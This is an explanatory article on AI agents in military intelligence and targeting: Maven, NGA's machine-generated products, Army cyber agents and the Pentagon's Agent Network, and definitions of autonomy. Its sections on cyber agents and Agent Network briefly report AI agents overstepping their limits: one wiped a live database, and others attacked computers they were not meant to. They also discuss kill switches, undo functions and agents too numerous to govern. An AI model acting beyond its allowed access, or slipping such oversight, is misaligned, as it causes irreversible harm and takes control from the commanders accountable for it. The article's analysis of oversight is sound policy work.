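# Autonomy and Human Command in AI-Enabled Military Intelligence

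## Military intelligence, command and AI agents

Military intelligence is knowledge about foreign countries, hostile forces and places where troops may have to operate. Specialists gather, check and interpret it so that a commander can decide what to do. The term also covers this work and the organisations that do it. Armed forces have begun to give parts of the work to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over several steps using sensors, databases and other software. When agents, sensors and databases pass tasks and findings to one another with limited human direction, they form an autonomous intelligence network. How much freedom such a network should have is a new question, and understanding it requires some knowledge of how intelligence staffs work and what commanders are responsible for.

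### How a question becomes a finding

Intelligence officers usually describe their work as a cycle of five steps: direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) adds continuous evaluation and feedback. The Congressional Research Service (2022) also counts six activities and says their single purpose is to give commanders and national leaders relevant and timely intelligence. In practice, the steps overlap, and an urgent report can skip one.

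In a hypothetical case, the commander of a joint force (one that combines several services) plans to land troops at a port, and the enemy has ballistic missiles on trucks. The commander is responsible for direction and states what he or she must know in order to decide, here whether the missiles can reach the port. The intelligence staff breaks that into questions narrow enough to answer with a sensor, such as where the launchers are today. The Air Force's illustration narrows a question about the state of an enemy's whole air defence system to one about the current location of a single SA-20 battery, a unit of surface-to-air missiles.

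The next step is collection management, which means allocating scarce sensors among competing requests. It includes requirements management, which is deciding which questions to answer and in what order, and operations management, which is choosing the sensor and the time and arranging for people to process the result. In American practice, the combatant commander, who runs US operations in a region, holds authority over collection there, but the region's intelligence director usually exercises it and can approve, change or refuse a request. Scheduling reconnaissance aircraft is often delegated to the commander of the air forces, while the National Security Agency keeps its authority over the strategic systems that intercept signals. For the port, the director approves the request, and a satellite photographs a forest road with a long vehicle half under the trees.

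Processing turns the raw data into a form analysts can read, search and compare. A technician or a program marks the vehicle as a possible launcher. The U.S. Air Force wants time-sensitive information, including threat warnings and targeting data, sent out directly from this step, before anyone has weighed it against every other source. The captain of a ship off the port may therefore hear of a possible launcher before an analyst has studied it.

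During analysis, an analyst decides whether a "possible" identification becomes "probable" or is dropped. The analyst files the report with related ones, judges how reliable and credible each source is, compares all of this with what the staff already knew, and decides what it means. Combining all the sources into one assessment is called fusion. Suppose a radio intercept places a missile unit's headquarters nearby and an informant reports a launcher in the forest. Together with the satellite warning, three sources now seem to agree. But if the informant got the story from an allied officer who had read the satellite warning, there are only two sources, and only the satellite warning concerns this vehicle. This is called circular reporting, in which one original report arrives by several routes and is mistaken for independent confirmation. The Air Force attributes it to agencies retransmitting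 one another's information.

The analyst identifies a probable launcher and states a level of confidence. Dissemination gets that finding to the commander, the planners and the units at risk early enough to be useful. Their complaints and further questions then shape the next round of collection.

### From a finding to a strike

Nobody has yet proposed attacking the vehicle. Such a proposal is called a target nomination, and it starts a separate process with its own staff and checks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American targeting manual, defines a target broadly as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for possible action. Something can therefore be a target long before anyone has decided to attack it.

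A fixed object, such as the depot that stores the missiles' fuel, goes through the slower process. Staff open an electronic folder on it and add detail. In an optional step called vetting, they ask the intelligence agencies to check that the depot does what the folder describes. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. A validation board then considers whether the target fits the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. The commanders of the land, sea and air forces nominate validated targets for a given period, and the joint force commander approves a ranked list. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list.

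A truck will have left before the board meets. The Joint Chiefs give mobile ballistic missiles as an example of a "time-sensitive target", one so dangerous or so fleeting that the commander will pull sensors and weapons off other work to deal with it. Only the joint force commander may place a target or set of targets in this class, and the planning happens in advance. When a launcher then appears, the staff work through six steps:

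- **Find.** Staff judge whether the detection is a potential target, something to discard or protect, or still unknown.
- **Fix.** Sensors and analysts confirm what the vehicle is and exactly where it stands, and estimate how long it will remain open to attack.
- **Track.** Sensors keep it in view.
- **Target.** Operations staff check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval under the commander's guidance. Where the likely harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.
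- **Engage.** A crew carries out the attack.
- **Assess.** Staff make a first estimate of the result.

Faster targeting changes who makes which decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to make as many decisions as they can beforehand, and accept that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost in a single step, with a much shorter approval. By then the commander has long since decided that launchers are worth attacking, and much of what remains is the intelligence judgment of whether a particular vehicle is a launcher.

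### Command, control and intent

Command, as distinct from control, is the authority a person lawfully holds over subordinates by rank or assignment, together with the responsibility that comes with it. According to the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), only an individual can hold command, never a group or an institution. Commanders can authorise others to act on their behalf, but they keep overall responsibility and are accountable for what happens "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) likewise states that subordinates answer to the commander for how they use delegated authority, while the commander alone answers for what they do with it.

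Control means directing and correcting what people and units do. The Australian Defence Force lists direction and feedback first among the ways to achieve it. In the port case, the collection manager exercises control by sending a drone to the forest road, seeing that cloud has spoiled the pictures and sending it back an hour later. The joint force commander commands both flights even if unaware of them. Commanders can also be prosecuted for failures of control. Under Australia's criminal code, they are liable for a subordinate's war crime if they knew of it, or were reckless about the possibility, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report it.

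Software can do some of the work of control, such as scheduling sensors, comparing results with orders and flagging gaps. Command is harder to hand over. The Australians hold that it depends on "actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology". That is a claim about ability, and better machines might one day weaken it. Accountability is a more durable reason to keep command with people, since a superior or a court can call an officer to account but can do nothing comparable to a program.

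No commander can direct everything, so armies also rely on commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Subordinates choose their own means within that intent. The U.S. Army illustrates this with Ulysses Grant's April 1864 letter to William Sherman. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as possible into the enemy's interior, left the method to him, and asked only to see his plan early. Sherman's reply gave the plan and spelled out its purpose, which was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

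A commander's intent both permits and limits what subordinates may do. Suppose the commander at the port has written that the harbour must stay usable for ten days and that the neighbouring state must stay out of the war. A collection manager who loses contact with headquarters can work out that the drone should watch the forest road and must not cross the neighbour's border. The Australians generally favour leaving subordinates free, but note that offensive cyber operations usually call for more detailed orders. Whether software can work to an intent as Sherman did is a problem for the theory of delegation.

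### What an AI agent adds

Intelligence services adopted machine learning because they were collecting more data than their analysts could review. In *Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age*, Weinbaum and Shanahan (2018) described data in too many formats on unconnected systems, and analysts who could not combine sources in time to be useful. Shanahan, then an Air Force general, led Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began by applying computer vision to drone video.

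The basic tool for such work is an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a label with a score, such as "launcher, 87 per cent". A search tool returns stored records when an analyst types a query. Both tools then stop, and a person decides what to ask next.

American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, a 2025 article by a scholar who is also an Army reserve officer, describes AI agents as goal-oriented software that runs on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. A person gives the agent a goal, such as establishing whether a vehicle on a forest road is a launcher. The model generates a first step and calls a tool, such as a classifier, to carry it out. The result goes back into the model, which generates the next step, such as pulling last month's images of the road, searching intercepts, requesting another satellite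 pass or drafting the assessment. Unlike in older automation, nobody fixes the sequence beforehand. The scholar expects agents to combine sources, model threats and draft plans for a much smaller staff. In his trials, the best design kept people in a continuous exchange with the software. One risk he names is that untrained users will let a model do their thinking.

The older term "decision-support system" describes a system by its role, which is to inform or recommend while leaving the decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date the first ones to the 1970s, when programmers built them from elaborate decision trees. A classifier, a search tool or an agent can be part of one. The label can mislead when applied to agents because it fits only some of their functions. The agent in the forest road example only supports the decision to strike. But if its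 request for another satellite pass goes through without a person's approval, it has done more than advise on where to point the satellite.

### Why intelligence is an unusual case

The debate about military autonomy developed around weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human input. An intelligence system mostly produces assessments, such as that a vehicle in a photograph is a launcher. If an assessment is wrong, the people who act on it may cause harm without ever having seen the photograph.

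Wood and colleagues partly support the view that intelligence systems need less control than systems that recommend targets. In their view, a system that processes intelligence need not displace human judgment on the gravest decisions, whereas one that recommends targets may let people offload the choice of who lives or dies. Yet they also point out that both kinds of system can make the same mistake, and that only the significance of the output differs. That difference can be small when the commander has already ranked launchers as targets to attack at short notice, because identifying an object as a "launcher" in an intelligence report then comes close to nominating it as a target.

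Some errors never reach a decision-maker. Suppose the software mistakes a missile launcher for a timber lorry and doesn't report it. No one receives a proposal to strike the launcher, and its missiles hit a port. A rule requiring a person's consent before every attack would not have helped, because it applies only when an attack is proposed. Collecting intelligence also has effects of its own, regardless of what anyone concludes from it. A drone near a border can provoke a neighbouring state, and breaking into a computer network to read its contents is already an act against its owner.

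An armed force that uses AI agents for intelligence work has to decide what it means by calling a system autonomous, since the same system may be free to search an archive but forbidden to move a satellite. It also has to decide how much human control to keep over each kind of task, from translating an intercept to naming a target. Its allies, adversaries and citizens will want to know what it has committed to, because most of the existing rules concern weapons and may not apply to intelligence work until someone proposes a strike.

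## AI agent networks in military intelligence today

At the end of 2026, the AI that American intelligence staffs use every day is still mostly classifiers and search tools on a shared map, with some agents attached. The Pentagon is building a network of agents to add to it, and the U.S. Army has agents working on its own computer networks under close supervision. Agents that pass tasks to one another across a whole headquarters are still only planned. Official announcements tend to obscure which systems are in use and which are still being built, because a "launch" can mean that development has only begun.

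### Maven

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a drone-video effort that began in 2017. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then became the main partner and now supplies the platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public account of the system. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepts, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who helped found the project, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

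A computer-vision model finds a vehicle in the imagery and draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user can then select the object as a target. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all without leaving the program. Maven combines steps that the Joint Chiefs' targeting manual describes separately, from finding a target to assessing the damage. A person acts at least twice, to check the label and to give the order.

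Maven also has tools built on large language models. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, one answers questions about files a user uploads, another offers assistants that can access an organisation's data and tools, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which drone sensor detections passed into Maven, where an agent recommended what to do next. This comes close to an autonomous intelligence network, because one machine's output triggers a recommendation from another. But the example comes from the vendor, so it is weak evidence of how much work military staffs give to such agents.

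Use of the platform has grown quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. In September 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps announced a licence that gives every marine access (*Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the total at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, took place between those dates. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

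CSIS says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, ten times what had been possible before. It also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. These figures measure speed and staffing but not mistaken identifications, so they cannot support CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour.

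NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025), a notice from NATO's communications agency. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with clearance for exercises and missions on classified networks. NATO (2026) used a narrower phrase, "full technical operational capability", and a system can be technically ready and accredited well before staffs have learned to rely on it.

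Colonel Arnel David, who directs the NATO task force, told a conference in Brussels that his team had connected 15 systems to the platform in less than a year. His stated aim is a chain that links sensors and weapons across several nations (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026). Some allies are wary of depending on an American supplier. The French army has tested its own system, Arcadia, and the Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. By contrast, Poland has signed a contract for Maven, Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

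### Intelligence that no person has handled

An analyst is supposed to check Maven's labels. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps for the US government, uses more automation for some of its products. In June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency was circulating intelligence that had "not been touched by human hands". Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that these products carry a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. Whitworth wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to see the label so that they could ask further questions.

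The head of the agency made the statement in public, so there is little reason to doubt that such products exist, but it is harder to tell how widespread they are. The label includes a grid that shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only sent out the result, which implies that people still do part of the work on some labelled products. The agency declined to release the label or its full wording. Whitworth also said that a human "may" need to double-check work on targeting, warning of attack and the safety of navigation, but he did not describe this as a fixed rule. His remarks therefore leave open whether an entirely automatic product has ever contributed to a strike.

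An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, written after Whitworth had left the post, makes the weaker claim that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with "minimal human involvement". On accuracy, NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency's part of Maven has helped with several aims, including improving models to match or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This is the agency's own assessment, and it concerns objects in images. An intelligence report usually also has to explain what an object is doing there and why it matters.

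### Agents on the Army's own networks

Army Cyber Command operates and defends the Army's computer networks and attacks enemy networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel, to develop agents for this work. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the group gave agents the same job titles as people, starting with a handful of roles such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team, a defensive unit, made up of agents.

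The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no damage. People check the agents' actions and retrain them before letting them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none had "strayed to this point".

All of this work still had a human in the loop, meaning the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts. Agent teams checked in with a human team every day. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board inside the command decides, task by task, whether an agent may continue without supervision. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* traces the board's oversight back to an earlier AI tool called QUESCRIBE, so the board predates the agents.

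Eubank wants to loosen the limits as the agents improve because of their speed. He says an agent can finish in two days what takes an analytic support officer six months. If that is even roughly right, a person who checks every step will soon be the slowest part of the system.

Project Griffin, which the Army is still buying, would loosen them considerably. Its agents would read data from sensors across the Army's networks and carry out defensive measures automatically. Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) sets out the safeguards the Army has asked for:

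- a complete record of every action the agents take
- confidence thresholds, which administrators can adjust, that determine how strongly the system may respond
- a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels of response within seconds
- an "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have already given

Under this design, people make much of their judgment in advance, when they set the thresholds. The kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem while the action is still pending. The undo function can restore a blocked connection, but it can't recover the time a unit spent cut off. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". In October, he expected the Army to announce two awards that week from more than 100 submissions.

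### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The Pentagon's Agent Network is meant for intelligence about the enemy, whereas Army Cyber Command's agents mostly look after the Army's own computers. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced the network in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates the announcement to 25 June 2026. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Suppliers include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates AI tools.

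The agents are meant to scan "defense intelligence and operational systems" continuously and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds". In the hypothetical port landing, an agent might find a new detection on the forest road, pull the related intercepts, check which aircraft are in range and show the commander three possible responses before an analyst has opened the image. The notice describes the capability as launched, but it also includes plans for testing and evaluation "throughout development and fielding". In June 2026, therefore, the network was still being built, though parts of it relied on software already in use.

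According to the Department of War, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This rules out a system that decides on an attack and carries it out, but does not clearly rule out software that nominates targets. MeriTalk lists "predictive targeting" among the tasks the agents will support under human supervision. If the software compiles the list of options, commanders still choose, but only among the options it has found and based on its descriptions of them. How much is left for commanders to decide will depend on how easily they can inspect the evidence behind each option and the options the agents dropped.

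The agents may also be impossible to keep track of. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites a Pentagon intelligence-security official who works outside the programme. The official was enthusiastic about letting people across the department build their own agents, but said that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. The reporter paraphrases the official as saying that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

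This is one unnamed official's view of the department's agents in general, but it is understandable because when thousands of users can make agents, no central office has written or tested most of them. Maven already has tools for making agents, and David expects hundreds of people in NATO to be building new software on the alliance's version by the end of 2026.

The same article reports a technical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, and Sikka argues that it will therefore give false answers when a task requires more computation. His argument is weaker for an agent that can break a task into many steps and pass calculations to other programs. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents compress weeks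 of analysts' work into an afternoon. But he warned against confident agents that run without limits, a log or a person responsible for the decision, and cited a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

### A headquarters staff of agents

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries for the Pentagon, has a more distant goal of having AI agents interact with one another to support military operations. DefenseScoop's *DIA's artificial intelligence chief envisions 'agent-to-agents' interactions that support military operations* reports on remarks that Major General Robert Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, made at a conference in Tampa. The agency was then in the middle of a 90-day effort to build a common AI platform and was preparing a connection based on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI tools to reach outside data. Kinney estimated that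 agents, and agents working with other agents, would follow over the next year. He expected exchanges between agents to be a focus over the next two to five years, and said he did not want to overpromise.

Military headquarters divide their staff into numbered directorates, and Kinney imagined agents in each. A collection-management agent would exchange messages with agents in operations, which would do the same with others in logistics, planning and communications. In the port landing, the collection agent might report that cloud will delay the drone's pictures by an hour. The operations agent would move the aircraft's take-off, and the logistics agent would reschedule the fuel. Today an officer in each directorate would hear of the change and could object. Kinney would still have a person approve irreversible actions such as fires (attacks with weapons), but would accept lighter supervision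 elsewhere. Most of the messages in this example look harmless individually, but together they change the timing of an attack.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command also wants agents for attack. Its ECHOTRIBBLE programme is meant to produce software that finds targets in computer networks and "neutralizes" them, which can mean disabling them temporarily or completely. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained a document of answers to potential contractors that describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Soldiers at keyboards, including those of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, currently do most of this work.

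The programme is at an early stage. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the command's technology centre and a partner organisation picked one company's bid on 8 October 2026, after receiving 65 written proposals, and that the contract was still to follow. In its June slides, the Army planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic, since the company was picked only in October.

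Public material for bidders requires the tool to operate "with minimal human oversight". This is consistent with Eubank's statement that all agent work has a human in the loop, because he was describing current practice and the requirement is for a future product. But the phrase does not specify which decisions a person would keep. A person might approve each target and leave only the route to the software, or might name an enemy network and let the software decide what in it counts as a target, which would give the software far more authority.

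David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal and founder of a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that the plan was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked computers they were not meant to attack. An Army official speaking about Project Griffin called one such case, an OpenAI model's unintended attack on the company Hugging Face, a "reality check".

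### Israel, Ukraine and China

Israel's military has confirmed one targeting system, the Gospel, which it described in late 2023 as software that extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to an analyst, who is supposed to reach the same identification independently. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking sources. Both accounts describe systems that score or sort records, not agents that choose their own next step. In 2025 +972 and the *Guardian* reported that Israel's signals-intelligence unit was training a large language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, which would bring it closer to the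 American tools.

Ukraine's Delta resembles Maven in its basic design. It gathers drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on a shared digital map, and software called Avengers identifies Russian vehicles in the video. Delta's wide use is well established, but performance figures come mainly from the Ukrainian defence ministry, which has an incentive to report good results because it is fighting a war and promoting the country's defence industry.

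The public record on China consists largely of patents, purchasing notices and articles by military researchers. The security company Recorded Future examined such material in *Artificial Eyes* (2025) and judged that the Chinese military had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work and was probably using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Patents and purchasing notices are good evidence of what a military wants, but weak evidence of how its intelligence staff use the technology and even weaker evidence of who has to approve the results.

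### What machines and people do at each stage

Two other American tools handle particular stages of the intelligence cycle. The National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, and the CIA's OSIRIS summarises open sources and answers analysts' questions, according to The Cipher Brief. The table lists the American systems by stage, with two rows for the steps after the intelligence is ready.

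| Stage | What the machine does | Where a person intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Agent Network, in development, is to scan for developments continuously, without waiting for a new question. | The commander sets the questions and priorities. |
| Collection | The DIA plans a collection-management agent that exchanges information with agents in other directorates. | Collection managers allocate sensors today. How much they would approve under the plan is unsettled. |
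| Processing | Maven labels objects in imagery. National Security Agency software identifies speakers and translates. | Analysts confirm or correct Maven's labels, and concentrate on the intercepts the software has singled out. |
| Analysis | Maven's language-model tools and OSIRIS search, summarise and answer questions. Some NGA software interprets images by itself. | Analysts ask the questions and judge the answers. For NGA's fully automatic products, nobody does so before release. |
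| Dissemination | NGA software labels and sends out some products. | Recipients see the label and can ask questions afterwards. |
| Strike options | Maven ranks aircraft and weapons for a chosen target. Agent Network is to present options within seconds. | A user selects the target and orders the strike in Maven. Commanders are to decide on Agent Network's options. |
| Action in computer networks | Army agents do defensive work. Project Griffin is to respond to intruders automatically, and ECHOTRIBBLE is to attack. | People approve the current agents' work. Griffin's administrators would set thresholds and could stop or reverse actions. ECHOTRIBBLE calls for "minimal" oversight. |

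## What autonomy means in an intelligence system

An automated machine performs a task by following steps fixed in advance. Autonomy means something more, but engineers, officers and standards bodies disagree about what. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, notes that fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control. The institute holds that autonomy begins when a task is too complex for programmers to write out the right behaviour for every situation. At that point, even the developers cannot always predict what the system will do.

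The choice of definition has practical consequences. Depending on what the word means, an order restricting "autonomous systems" could cover every burglar alarm on a base, or exempt a network of agents that runs for days unsupervised. Four cases from the hypothetical port landing show where each definition draws the line:

- **Linked cameras.** A wide-angle camera on a tower detects movement on the forest road and turns a second camera, with a longer lens, towards it. The rule never changes.
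- **Scheduled search.** At two o'clock every night, a program searches the archive for new reports of missile launchers within 100 kilometres of the port and saves them in a folder.
- **Replanning agent.** An AI agent has to establish whether a vehicle on the road is a launcher. Cloud moves in, so the agent drops the photographs it had planned, searches intercepts for fuel deliveries and requests a pass by a radar satellite, which can see through cloud.
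- **Agents that task one another.** One agent reports a vehicle, another redirects a drone to look at it, and a third drafts a warning. No person takes part until the draft is ready.

The cameras and the search are plain automation. A definition of autonomy that helps a commander should separate them from the two agent cases and show how much freedom the commander is granting.

### Independence from people and from outside links

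The simplest definition of autonomy, working without people, ranks some systems in the wrong order. The cameras and the nightly search can both run for months with nobody present, so both count as autonomous. The replanning agent is more autonomous than the cameras, but this definition ranks it below them because it has to wait for someone to approve the radar pass.

Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, uses a stricter definition. He applies the term only to sensors and software on board a drone, robot or missile that can carry out a whole mission without human instructions or external data. A drone that needs a constant satellite-navigation signal, or a distant radar to find its targets, does not qualify. He excludes such systems because Russian jamming in Ukraine has made weapons that depend on outside signals much less effective. He also runs a company that develops autonomous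 systems for drones and robots, so he has a commercial interest in how armies define autonomy.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, takes a similar position. It recommends calling a system that depends on outside entities for important functions "cooperative rather than autonomous", and it avoids the word "autonomous" for driving systems.

The strict view fits a drone under jamming but works badly for intelligence. The replanning agent depends on an archive and a satellite, and the agents that task one another depend on links by design. Such a network could redirect drones for a week without human involvement and still not count as autonomous. Goncharuk himself expects future forces to work as meshed networks in which a ground sensor cues a drone with no human in the loop, although that drone would rely on external data. The strict view could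 accommodate this case by treating the whole network, including the sensor, as the system, but then whether a system is autonomous would depend on where one draws its boundary, and any system is self-sufficient if the boundary is wide enough.

Separating control from information eases the difficulty. Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, similarly defines autonomy as freedom to operate without external control or influence. Yet his table of degrees of autonomy gives fully autonomous systems extensive access to information and communications. The definition and the table are consistent if "external control" means orders. Orders can narrow a system's choices, but receiving images over a link gives it more to choose from without making it less autonomous.

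The strict view does raise the question of what the system should do when a link fails. Any definition for commanders has to cover this, because a drone that loses contact over the forest road also loses its supervisor.

### Levels of automation

Another approach treats autonomy as a matter of degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined it into the model that most later work cites. They divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For decisions, the scale runs as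 follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if a person approves.
6. It gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

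The scale is useful for describing a single decision. A replanning agent's decision to request radar coverage is at level 5 if the request waits for an officer's approval, level 6 if the officer has ten minutes to stop it, and level 7 if it goes straight through with a notice afterwards.

It works less well for whole systems. The linked cameras reach level 10 because they turn without consulting anyone, although they have nothing to decide. The scale records who makes a decision but not how much there is to decide. The four functions also nest inside one another. To the commander, everything the replanning agent does is acquiring information, but to do this the agent analyses the weather, selects a sensor and sends a request, so acquiring information itself involves all four functions. The agents that task one another don't fit the scale. As Alberts points out, the existing scales describe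 one machine working with some number of people, so they have no level for a machine that approves another machine's recommendation.

In 2012 a task force of advisers urged the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. It argued that a system performs many functions at once, only some of which need a person's approval, so it can be at several levels at the same time. It also said the armed services had come to treat the levels as stages of technical progress. They spent time and money on reconciling definitions and adding computer functions, and neglected how operators and machines would work together. A level assigned to an aircraft also would not reveal the problems that arise when designers neglect the wider system. The task force gave the example of Predator drones, whose data required 30 per cent more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

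This argument is strong against giving a whole system a single number, but weaker against the 2000 model, which sets a separate level for each function. The task force accepted that later users had misread Sheridan's earlier work, and Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

Driving levels have lasted partly because they describe one activity, whereas intelligence work has no single activity that one scale could cover. Even for driving, SAE International says that an accurate description must include, for most levels, the conditions the system was designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at level 4 for decades because they run on enclosed tracks. A level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer, despite its lower level.

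### Autonomy of functions

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025), both at the US National Defense University, start from the separation of functions. They warn that a system may be autonomous in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole. They ask anyone who uses the word "autonomy" to state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how the autonomy and its limits will work in operations.

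This approach works well for the replanning agent, which can search the archive and plan its inquiry autonomously but needs an officer's approval to move the satellite. The agent as a whole need not be classed as autonomous or not. The approach also fits American policy on weapons, which distinguishes them by whether a person or the system selects the target.

Deciding where one function ends and the next begins is harder. Annett and Giordano would allow a system more latitude to gather intelligence and classify sensor data, and would require immediate human approval to designate a target. But in the port case these functions overlap, because labelling a vehicle "launcher" comes close to nominating it as a target. Someone has to trace where each function's output goes before deciding how much freedom to allow it.

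A list of functions can also fail to show the combined effect of agents that each stay within their permissions. Agents that report vehicles, move drones and draft warnings could together shift surveillance from the harbour to the forest without anyone approving that change of priority.

### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, revive levels in a form designed for current software. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without involving its user, and they name each level after what the user does. Applied to the vehicle on the forest road, the levels look like this:

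- **Operator (level 1).** The analyst plans the inquiry and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as summarising an intercept.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** The analyst and the agent share a plan and divide the work. The analyst can edit anything or take over.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks for the analyst's knowledge and preferences. The analyst can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over.
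- **Approver (level 4).** The agent turns to the analyst only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval.
- **Observer (level 5).** The analyst can read the log and switch the agent off, and has no other control.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, also includes a scale on which "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3. The order is reversed because the words on that scale describe the AI's role, not the user's.

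Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act, including the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only search an archive but runs for a week unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that could redirect a satellite but must ask each time has low autonomy and high agency. These are different risks for a commander, and a single level covering both autonomy and agency would conceal one of them.

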